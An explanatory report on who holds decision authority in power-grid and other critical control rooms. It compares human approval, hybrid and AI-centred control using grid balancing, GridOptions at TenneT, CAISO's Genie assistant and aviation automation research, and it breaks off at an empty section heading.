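# Who decides in critical systems: human-in-the-loop, hybrid and AI-centred control

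## What it means to decide in a control room

In a control room, a few people monitor and direct a large physical system, such as a power grid, a railway, a stretch of airspace, a water works or a chemical plant. The person on shift is the control-room operator. The infrastructure company is the organisation that owns or runs the system and answers to a regulator for it. The operator works through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment such as generators and pumps, as distinct from the company's office computers. Some of that software now includes AI, and people who study or run these systems disagree about how much the AI should decide.

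Their disagreement concerns decision authority, which is the right, granted by design or by rule, to select an action and have the system carry it out. This authority can differ from effective control, which is the ability to change what the system does. A railway controller may have the right to stop a train but no means of doing so in the seconds that remain. Balancing a power grid illustrates the difference well because it involves both reactions too fast for any person and choices that an operator has a quarter of an hour to make.

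### Keeping the grid in balance

A transmission grid cannot store electricity, so power stations must feed in exactly as much as customers draw. Frequency, the rate at which the alternating current swings back and forth, shows how closely supply matches demand. It should stay at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, compares an interconnected network to one large machine in which all the generators work together. The machine speeds up and frequency rises when there is too much supply, and both fall when there is too little.

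Suppose a large generator drops out, as happens daily on a grid of that size. If a short circuit is the cause, a protective relay acts first. It measures current and voltage, and when the readings match a fault it triggers a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt the current. According to IET (2022), the British engineering institution, relays needed only a few milliseconds by 1976, while the breaker still needs nearly two cycles of the current, or about 40 milliseconds on a European grid. No person takes part, because the sequence is too fast for anyone to react.

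The rest of the grid is now short of power. For the first seconds, the heavy spinning parts of the remaining generators ease the shortage by giving up some of their stored energy, and motors all over the network slow down and draw less. Then the governors respond. A governor controls a generator's speed, much like cruise control in a car, and a setting called droop determines how strongly it responds. A typical droop of 5% means that a frequency error of 5%, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, would call up the generator's full capacity. So if frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, a 600-megawatt unit with capacity to spare produces about 20 megawatts more. Governors act within milliseconds to seconds, with no signal from any control room. In continental Europe they draw on a common reserve of roughly 3,000 megawatts in either direction. According to the Austrian grid operator APG, this reserve activates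 whenever frequency leaves 50 hertz and must be fully available within 30 seconds.

If grid frequency falls far enough, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less. People decide who will lose power well before this happens, by choosing which loads the relays will cut and at what frequency.

Governors stop the fall, but they do not bring frequency back to its proper value. That is the work of automatic generation control, software in the control centre that adjusts power stations over the following minutes. Every two to six seconds it collects readings from across the grid and computes a number called area control error, which measures how far one operator's area is from doing its share. Leaving aside corrections for faulty meters and clock drift, the formula is:

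Area control error = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the power flowing between the area and its neighbours, with inflow counted as negative. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that expresses how much the area must contribute when frequency deviates from its target. In an example from NERC, an area has bought 300 megawatts but is receiving 310, its bias is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and frequency stands at 60.01 hertz. The interchange term is −10 megawatts and the frequency term is −5, so the error is −10 − (−5), or −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though frequency is slightly high, because its 10-megawatt shortfall exceeds the 5 megawatts by which it should reduce output to help correct the frequency. An operator who looked only at frequency would cut generation instead. The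 software calculates the correct adjustment every few seconds and sends instructions to the power stations without human approval.

Human operators step in if the imbalance lasts 15 minutes. They switch by hand to a slower reserve and instruct individual power stations to feed in more or less, according to *Grid stability*, a public explanation by Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid. The operator has to judge how large the imbalance will become and which offer of reserve to take up. However, Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that an AI tool at Swissgrid now deploys control energy automatically.

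Most of the balancing loop ran without human decisions long before anyone proposed to put AI in it. AI changes where the rule comes from. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules to predictable results, from systems that derive their decisions from data, often in ways that people cannot follow. A learned controller, a control program whose rule for choosing actions came from data or simulation rather than from an engineer, is the second kind. Anyone who knows a governor's droop can calculate how the governor will respond at 59.9 hertz. An engineer can test a learned controller, but there may be no single setting from which to calculate its response.

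The time scales also limit what a person can contribute in an emergency. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Three losses of generation within seconds removed 2,200 megawatts, S&P Global reported, and the automatic disconnection of customers started but could not stop the collapse. Voltage control failed before the balance between generation and demand did. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel identified many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how companies regulated voltage. Once the cascade had begun, operators had too little time to choose a response. But several of the causes the panel listed were matters of design and practice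 that people had settled before that day, and in a collapse this fast those earlier decisions matter most.

### Four functions that a machine can take over separately

A machine can do part of the job of balancing and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Automatic generation control does all four. It polls the meters, computes the area control error, works out which power stations should change their output and by how much, and sends the signals. In the traditional form of the slower, manual reserve, machines gather and process the readings, and the operator selects the power station and gives the instruction.

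Gathering information is a little less harmless than its place on this list suggests. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes what happens when an airliner's engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the system delays the fire bell until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed by which the crew must decide whether to continue the take-off. There are good reasons for this delay, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant taught control-room designers that there are also good reasons to suppress some alarms. Still, although the pilot has full authority over the aircraft, someone else has determined what the pilot hears and when. The same is true for any operator who works from a filtered alarm list.

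Leaving the last function, execution, entirely to people also carries risk. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full thrust and pulled up, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier were still out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together. The warning had worked and the crew had chosen correctly, but the failure was in execution, the function that aviation had been most reluctant to automate.

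### One switch at five levels

For each of these functions, the machine can do more or less before a person has a say. The usual measure is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the simplified wording now common, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists all the options at level 2, and narrows them to a few at level 3. At level 8 it acts and reports only if the operator asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it.

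The levels in between matter most in a control room. Suppose a line is overloaded, and opening one circuit breaker at a substation would send the current by another route.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests opening the breaker | Opens it, or does something else |
| 5 | Suggests it, and opens the breaker if the operator approves | Approval, without which nothing happens |
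| 6 | Announces that it will open the breaker in 60 seconds, then does so | A veto, for 60 seconds |
| 7 | Opens the breaker, then always reports it | Closing it again, if that still helps |
| 10 | Opens the breaker and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does not respond, though on an ordinary day they may feel the same to the person at the desk. If the operator is on the telephone or dealing with nine other alarms, at level 5 the breaker stays closed and the line stays overloaded, while at level 6 the breaker opens. A designer has to choose one of these outcomes, although neither is safe in itself (an overloaded line, for example, can fail while the system waits for approval).

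A low level of automation can also leave little room for judgment. Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4 because it only advises. It calls out "climb", and the pilots may disregard it if they are certain that it is wrong, but they are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A high level is not always cause for alarm. A protective relay is at level 7 or above because it opens its breaker first and leaves a record afterwards, but relays have worked that way for decades under a narrow rule that engineers can inspect.

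Critics have complained that the scale gives no guidance on which level to choose. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, that was never its purpose, because Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. A more practical gap for this report is that the scale describes one action at a time. It leaves out the person who chose the 60 seconds and the person who decided which actions would go to level 6.

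### Names for the arrangements

This gives three ways of organising a control room. In human-in-the-loop control, which covers everything up to level 5, the machine cannot carry out a consequential action until a person approves it. In hybrid control, people and AI both hold authority, which they divide by task or shift with the situation. They may share control by working on one function at the same time, or trade it by handing the whole function to the other. In AI-centred control, AI routinely selects and carries out actions within goals and limits that people set.

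A fourth term, human-on-the-loop control, describes supervision in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Level 6 fits this description, as does level 7 if the action can be undone in time. This kind of supervision occurs in AI-centred control and in the automated parts of hybrid control.

Other writers use these terms differently, and the meaning of "human-in-the-loop" varies the most. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, a paper on AI agents in business software, Cheng and Cheng (2026) reserve the term for systems in which AI drives the decisions and calls on a person selectively, for instance when the risk is high or the model's confidence is low. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which AI assists and people keep the final say. Liu and Xu apply "human-in-the-loop" to a grid dispatch system that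 runs by itself while load is steady and hands authority to a human dispatcher when a fault occurs, which this report would class as hybrid control. Because protection clears faults so quickly, that dispatcher mostly deals with the aftermath. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a promise to keep a human in the loop without also knowing what the machine does when the human doesn't respond.

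Cheng and Cheng envisage something like a series of stages that every control room will pass through, from human approval to AI-centred control. They suggest that when people keep approving similar actions, the record may show that the machine can safely take those actions alone. It may, but the approvals alone can't settle the matter, because an operator who approves everything without looking leaves the same record as one who checks each action.

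The stage theory does not fit control rooms well, because one room may use all three arrangements in the same hour and so not be at any single stage. The order is conceptual, from less machine authority to more. AI might activate reserves unaided while an operator approves every switching action on the main lines, and voltage control might pass back and forth between them as conditions change. Liu and Xu recommend this kind of mixture on principle, with AI having full authority over low-risk routine work, humans supervising its proposals at moderate risk, and humans making the final decision where the risk is high.

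### When authority and ability come apart

Knowing who holds authority is not enough to judge whether the arrangement is sound. Research on highly automated cars, where the same problem arises between driver and machine, distinguishes ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and perform it, including time, tools and staff as well as skill. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. Control is actually influencing events so that they go the way the actor wants. Responsibility is the duty to deal with something beforehand and the liability to blame afterwards.

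Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than their authority and ability allow them to meet. Having both authority and ability does not guarantee control, because an operator may still not act.

In the level 6 breaker example, the 60-second notice might appear during a storm, when the operator already has a dozen warnings on the screen. The operator still has a veto on paper, but lacks the time to study the notice and so loses the ability to make an informed decision, and with it control. If opening the breaker then blacks out a hospital, the log will record that an authorised person had a minute to object and did not. The inquiry will find the operator responsible, even though the operator was the party least able to affect the outcome.

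The reverse mismatch occurs when an experienced operator can see that a learned controller is making a mistake but has no right to switch it off, so the operator's ability is wasted. The right to change how work is divided between operator and machine is separate from the right to perform the work. A designer can let the operator take over at any time while allowing the machine only to propose a change, or can let the machine take over without the operator's approval. Either way, the people who specified, built and tested the system largely determine this division, though they are not in the control room when the operator has to work within it.

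### Four positions

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about who should decide. Some hold that a person should approve every consequential action, because a machine's mistake in a physical system may be irreversible. Others would share authority between people and AI and shift it with the situation, because they think neither is always the better judge. A third group would let AI act within limits that people set, arguing that much of the work is already too fast or too complex for human approval to add anything. A fourth group thinks this debate is misplaced because, whatever the arrangement is called, authority has moved to the designers, vendors and managers who set the limits and choose what the operator sees.

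Much of the dispute is about facts. If supervisors rarely notice errors in time, approval and override are both less useful than they appear. It also matters whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which is less obvious than it sounds, and whether staff could still run the system using its fallback, the simpler automation or manual operation that takes over when AI fails or someone switches it off. The remaining question is partly legal and moral: who should answer for the harm when an operator approved a recommendation that a vendor's software had produced and a manager had told staff to follow.

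## The case for human approval of every consequential action

People who want human approval start from responsibility. When a switching error blacks out a city, someone has to answer for it, and a computer program can't. They argue that the people who answer for safety must therefore keep the final decision on any action that could threaten it.

The rule can't cover relays and governors, which have to act too fast for approval. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to decide which consequential actions can wait for a person's approval. Rearranging a substation for tomorrow's power flows clearly qualifies, but an action needed within five minutes is harder to classify.

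### From the cockpit to the control room

The position comes from aviation, where it is called human-centred automation. Billings (1991), at NASA's Ames Research Center, presented the concept and guidelines for aircraft in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) drew on experience with highly automated airliners, including many incidents and a few serious accidents, to write a fuller set of principles for designers of air traffic management as well as aircraft. In a later book, Billings traced the main problems to the automation's complexity, coupling (how tightly its parts depend on one another), autonomy and opacity, and argued that other fast-changing systems share them. His remedy was a more cooperative relationship between people and machines.

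Autonomy and opacity matter most for approval. An autonomous machine acts without human judgment, and requiring approval prevents that. But approval alone doesn't make an opaque machine's actions easier to judge, and an operator who has to approve an action without understanding it has little control over it.

In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, took a similar position in guidance on operational technology. They wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their premise is that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection from physical harm to people and property.

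The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. They do not call for a ban. If AI only makes recommendations, they suggest passing these through the company's existing procedure for approving changes to its plant. When AI directly influences control, they warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so they want points at which a person has to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor.

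The agencies are firmer about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can produce plausible but false information, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. The agencies see more use for them in a company's business networks, perhaps using data exported from the plant.

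A company should also decide in advance when to stop relying on the AI. The agencies call for performance and safety thresholds below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual operation. For instance, a water company might return a pump to its old fixed rules if the AI's pressure forecasts had missed by more than a set margin for an hour.

The agencies state that following the document is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act creates binding duties.

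### The steps of an approval

Approval can mean anything from a glance at a pop-up window to an hour's study. A full version has five steps:

1. The AI proposes one or more actions, using current readings or a forecast.
2. A separate program tests each proposal on a model of the system. On a grid, it calculates how power would flow after the change, and how it would flow if any one line then failed.
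3. The operator sees the proposal along with the test results, including whatever the action would make worse.
4. The operator accepts, changes or rejects it. A changed proposal goes through the test again.
5. The system logs what the AI proposed, what the operator saw and what the operator chose.

Testing in a simulator offers good protection against an AI that produces a plausible but harmful switching sequence, because the simulated line will overload. It does not protect against bad input, because the simulator uses the same data as the AI. If the forecast of tomorrow's sunshine is wrong, both will be wrong, and the operator may be the only one who finds the forecast odd.

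The right to change a proposal matters because an operator who can only accept or reject it must either take the machine's whole plan or start from scratch. Starting from scratch has little appeal late in a busy shift.

### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has one of the first AI-based decision aids to reach a transmission control room. The aid is meant to relieve congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Congestion can set off cascading failures. To avoid it, TenneT has had to turn away new customers, postpone maintenance and spend more on redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output.

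In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a cheaper remedy. Lines meet at a substation on busbars, heavy conductors that a switch called a coupler can join or separate. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two, so power takes a different route through the network. The equipment is already there, and using it costs very little. The tool began with part of the 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land had attracted many solar parks and operators could control nine substations.

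The number of combinations makes the problem hard. If each of the nine substations had four possible arrangements, one with the coupler closed and three with it open, the network would have 4⁹, or 262,144, arrangements. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at once, which in this example cuts the number to 2,620. But the flows change through the day, so the program has to examine each arrangement at every time step, and again for each piece of equipment that might fail.

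It starts with a simplified calculation of the power flows, fast enough to cover every permitted arrangement. It rejects any arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. From the rest, it picks those that keep all lines within their limits for the longest stretches of the day, while keeping several options for every hour. The developers named this step Tetris selection.

Next the program assembles these arrangements into strategies, each of which specifies the layout of the network for every time step of the day. It treats the day as a route-finding problem. Every point on the map is one arrangement at one time, and moving to the next time step, with or without switching, has a cost:

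Cost = w₁ × line loading with everything working + w₂ × line loading after one failure + w₃ × number of times at which switching occurs + w₄ × number of open couplers + w₅ × amount of switching between arrangements

The best route through the map is a strategy, and the weights w₁ to w₅ express how much each objective matters. If all the weight is on avoiding switching, the best strategy is to leave the grid alone, even if some lines then carry more power. Nobody can say how much extra switching a cooler line is worth, so the program draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best strategies for each.

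That produces far too many strategies for anyone to read. The program groups them by the substations they use and takes a few from each group, such as the best on each objective and the best on average. This leaves 20 to 30 for the day, which TenneT's usual grid simulator then recalculates in full.

The operator sees a table of strategies that shows, for each time step, the highest line loading in normal conditions and after a failure, how many substations need switching and how many couplers would be open, with warnings in yellow and red. One strategy keeps every coupler closed all day, and operators prefer it when it works. On one day that Viebahn and colleagues describe, this strategy would have left the grid open to overloads for many hours if a line had failed, while an alternative removed all but one of these potential overloads.

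When the computer shows a table of options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, the operator can see that one strategy lowers the loading further but needs more switching. The operator can also consider facts the computer never had, such as a repair crew that is running late. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) class this approach as Evaluative AI in their user study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, using a term from a 2023 work by Miller. An evaluative tool gives evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the decision to the person. The hope is that people will neither follow the tool blindly nor ignore it.

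GridOptions suggests strategies but does not ask for approval to act. The operator chooses a strategy and carries it out, sometimes by telephoning instructions for a specific switch, which puts the tool at about level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Engineers wrote its objectives and search method, so it is not a learned controller, and the developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. Suggestions from a trained model would be harder to question.

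According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple strategies often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. But the full search was too slow for daily use, and new strategies every day could have overwhelmed the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist. Each day the software recalculated how the same strategies would perform, and the developers planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing new candidates with the operators.

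### What the operators' test measured

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the user study, one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust and then worked through 11 small tasks while the researchers noted whether they needed help. The researchers chose three operators for a second session, two because they had done very well in the first and one because he or she had done less well. They used the tool freely on broader tasks and then rated their workload and the tool's usability.

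| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The three operators in the second session followed almost exactly the sequence of steps the designers had expected.

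These are good results for an interface, but they show little about judgment, because success meant taking the correct next step in the software and the researchers did not measure whether the operator picked a good strategy. A workload of zero mostly suggests that the tasks were easy. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work for TenneT, acknowledge that a stressful situation might have given other results, and that the AI never offered a poor solution during the test. The second limitation matters a great deal, because the main reason to have a person approve the machine's proposals is to catch the bad ones.

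### Assistants for grid operators in North America

Grid organisations in the United States also promise that people will keep the final decision. PJM runs the largest American power market. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". PJM already uses an AI tool, HyperQ, to check applications from companies that want to connect new power plants, but this is office work outside the control room.

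At California's grid operator, CAISO, someone has to check every request to take a power station or line out of service for maintenance, because an error in the paperwork can cause trouble on the day. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, 2025) describes a pilot of Genie, a language-model assistant from the software company OATI. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, answers questions and suggests next steps. It retrieves past requests and operating procedures and cites them in its answers, which makes it less likely to invent information and lets the operator check what it says. Its suggestions were to remain advisory. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI began by meeting more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked.

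Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie was in production by 2026. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI and so has a product to sell, though CAISO's Gopinathan presented the project at the panel that Khuhro describes. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. Reviewing them takes roughly 40 hours of analysts' time. Genie now processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and has a report ready when the reviewers arrive. It also monitors critical outages and issues alerts as conditions change, but the reviewers keep final authority.

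Other projects are further from use. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, presents two designs from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. One, eGridGPT, would combine a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid used to test recommendations before an operator sees them. The other would help during storms, when a control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour. It would sort the alarms and present the operator with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the output of power stations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes how such tools could give operators recommendations in real time, but does not show one at work. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to support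 operators in real time, so more projects may follow.

The clearest example of a language model that an American grid operator uses daily is one that helps people review maintenance plans. This use fits the agencies' advice fairly well, because a reviewer with a night's analysis and a list of references can check a doubtful answer, and other people would still have to miss a mistake before it affected the grid.

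### When approval becomes a formality

An operator can approve an action without really deciding on it. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations in a shift, one of them is wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, longer than most shifts. An operator who approves each at a glance will be right 199 times, and managers will probably be satisfied. On this view approval is worse than useless, because when the bad recommendation goes through, the log makes the machine's decision look like a human one. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, provide evidence on how often this happens.

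The current tools give some grounds for the worry. At TenneT, operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches a strategy would change, because they already knew. That is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but it is also how people gradually stop checking. The laboratory's yes-or-no questions would reach operators in the middle of a flood of alarms, when they have the least time to consider an answer. When someone asked the panel that Khuhro describes how to guard against an AI that misses a critical event, part of the answer was that people remain as a second line of defence. That is true only if they also look at the requests the AI did not flag, but the AI saves time largely because they don't have to look at those.

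Defenders of approval reply that this is an argument against bad interfaces. An operator who has to choose among strategies with different drawbacks must at least compare them, though a tired one could just pick the first on the list. They also want operators to take part in the search. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) criticise GridOptions because the AI informs the operator but the operator can't direct the AI. In their proposed design, an operator who likes part of a strategy could keep the layout of one substation and ask the AI to search again with that layout unchanged. The operator would probably know the weak points of the resulting strategy, having helped to make it.

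Koster and colleagues also listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in the control room. As action approaches, time pressure rises and uncertainty about the forecast falls. In their design, the operator would compare plans for different weather the day before action is needed, and perhaps put off committing to any of them. After a sudden failure, the operator would only tell the AI which region to concentrate on and give it less than five minutes to find a remedy.

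The reply is convincing for decisions made the day before, when an operator has time to question a plan, change it and reconsider it. It is much less convincing for five-minute decisions, when the operator can steer the search but has hardly any time to question the result. Even for slower decisions, it is unproven. A trial in which the tool sometimes recommends something harmful would show whether better interfaces help operators refuse, but TenneT's study didn't include one.

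### What the company has to provide

For approval to be more than a formality, an infrastructure company needs staff who could have made the decision without the tool. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when the two disagree. This training has to continue after the tool proves reliable, because manual skill fades without use. A New York audit of how utilities use AI has already cited their "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

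The number of staff matters as well as their skill. If CAISO's 40 hours of review cover the roughly 700 new requests that arrive each day, people were spending about three and a half minutes on each. An assistant that does the routine part could give them more time for the difficult requests. It could also let the company employ fewer reviewers, who would then have time for little more than approving requests. Managers must choose between these uses, since the same software allows both.

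The design also has to give operators enough time to decide. TenneT's operators run their analysis the evening before, and they told the developers that they could wait an hour for results. For decisions closer to real time, a company should work out how long a proper check takes and require approval only for actions that can wait that long. It also has to plan for an operator who doesn't answer, either by having the system wait in a safe condition or by having a conventional control take over when the deadline passes. Operators must be able to refuse an action without having to justify the delay to a manager who measures their work by approvals per hour.

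Finally, the company needs records that would let an outsider reconstruct the decision. The agencies recommend keeping timestamped logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity clearly distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines. To show that an approval was real, the log should also include the options on the screen, how long the operator looked at them, any changes they made and the reasons for a refusal. But an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

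## The case for sharing authority and shifting it with the situation

An operator may have an hour to question tomorrow's switching plan, but less than five minutes to find a remedy after a line fails. Supporters of hybrid control would therefore let a person decide when there is time to think, let the machine decide when there isn't, and write rules for transferring authority between them.

Designers long compared people with machines and gave each function to whichever did it better. A list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 credited people with improvisation, pattern recognition and judgment, and machines with speed, precision and repetitive work. Inagaki objects that a person who is usually better at a task may not be better at the end of a long shift or with only seconds left. So the designer has to decide who does what and when. No fixed assignment would suit a whole airline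 flight, for example. Pilots usually control both the aircraft's course and its climb during take-off, often leave both to the automation while cruising, and may take one of them back for the landing.

### Sharing a function or trading it

Inagaki distinguishes three ways for a person and a computer to share control of one function. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do, as power steering adds to a driver's strength. On some aircraft, the pilot can also add force to an autopilot's manoeuvre that seems too weak. In relief, the computer makes the work less tiring, for example by nudging the steering wheel to keep a car near the centre of its lane. In partitioning, each party takes a different part of the function, so a driver might steer while the computer controls the speed. In a control room, the operator could choose which substations to rearrange while the AI works out the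 order of switching.

Trading a whole function between a person and a machine requires more of both than sharing it does. A lane-keeping aid can help a driver without being able to drive, but a machine that takes over a function completely must be able to do all of it, and so must the person who takes it back.

### Rules that trigger a shift

Adaptive automation shares or trades functions according to a rule about when a change would help, so not every transfer of control is adaptive. Inagaki describes pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force air traffic control to send them to the opposite runway. That runway lacks the equipment for automatic landings, so they have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. This transfer isn't adaptive because control passes to the pilots without any rule for checking whether they can cope with it.

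The idea dates from a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. Researchers trying to put AI in the cockpit found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They began to ask which should act in which circumstances.

Critical-event rules are the simplest way to shift authority. They transfer a function between operator and machine when a specified event occurs, so the system only needs a reliable way to detect that event. The machine can take over without approval (emergency logic), prepare the action and wait for approval (executive logic), or take over only the less important tasks so that the operator can concentrate on the rest. The weakness of these rules is that the same event may overwhelm one operator and hardly trouble another.

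Measurement-based rules shift control in response to signs from the individual operator, such as heart rate, pupil size or task performance. But some operators will object to constant monitoring, the sensors may react to trivial changes, and poor performance shows up only after the operator needed help. Model-based rules are meant to predict overload from a model of what the operator intends or of how tasks compete for attention. They could act earlier, but no one has a good enough model of the operator.

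Critical events look like the best trigger for shifting authority in infrastructure. A company can define the trigger as a line loading and a number of minutes, test it in a simulator and show it to a regulator. After an accident, the company would struggle to justify having shifted authority because an operator's pulse rose.

### Who may start the shift

Letting only the operator start a shift of control respects the principle that people keep final authority. But the engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. The experiments that Inagaki reviews gave mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate a second task. In another, machine-initiated shifts seemed to work better when workload changed abruptly. In a third, tired people were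 less likely to switch on automation they should have used. These were all laboratory experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a grid operator would ask for help too late.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to compare a machine that warns with a machine that acts. Their example is a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. For a warning to prevent the accident, three things have to go right:

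P(warning prevents accident) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and more if drivers sometimes ignore warnings or respond too late. Both designs are equally likely to intervene by mistake, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless emergency braking on a clear road may cause a collision from behind. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, but a warning would then leave the driver even less time to respond.

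Their analysis favours machine-initiated action where false alarms are rare or do little damage. On a grid, a false alarm could lead the AI to open a breaker for no reason, which might be harmless at one substation but cut off customers at another. A company would have to assess the likelihood and harm of false alarms separately for each action.

When a machine can step in, designers must still decide whether the person can overrule it. Soft protection allows this, while hard protection doesn't. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up alongside. With hard protection, the computer ignores the steering for a moment. With soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre can push through. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes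 prefer soft protection even though it may not stop every error. He recommends that the system first help the driver see the situation, then warn, and act only if the problem continues or little time remains.

Control-room software with soft protection might ask for a second confirmation before carrying out a dangerous switching command, while hard protection would reject the command. Soft protection is useful only if the operator has time to respond.

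### An engine failure on the runway

The best-known argument for trading authority concerns an airliner whose engine fails during the take-off run. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculate beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. They should stop if the engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing.

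The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and begin to close the throttles. Inagaki notes that inappropriate attempts to stop lead to overrun accidents every year.

His model starts from the moment an alert sounds and makes three main assumptions:

- The sensor may be wrong, so the engine may be fine.
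- The pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost, which varies with the situation.

The model then compares the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it. To calculate each expected loss, it multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given that the alert has sounded, and adds up the results.

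Far below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is still runway ahead and a little time to find out whether the alert is false. Very close to V1, a moment's hesitation can be as bad as the wrong choice, so the computer should decide if the pilot might be unable to tell whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

The cockpit message "engine failure" means stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. Inagaki says that if the pilot is to have authority at all times, the display should show "go" or "abort" instead. But when he and his colleagues tested this, the better display alone did not lead to decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

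The conclusion is proved for a model, and how quickly authority should shift depends on probabilities and losses that someone has to estimate. The proof does refute the claim that one party must always be the right one to decide.

### A constructed example from the grid

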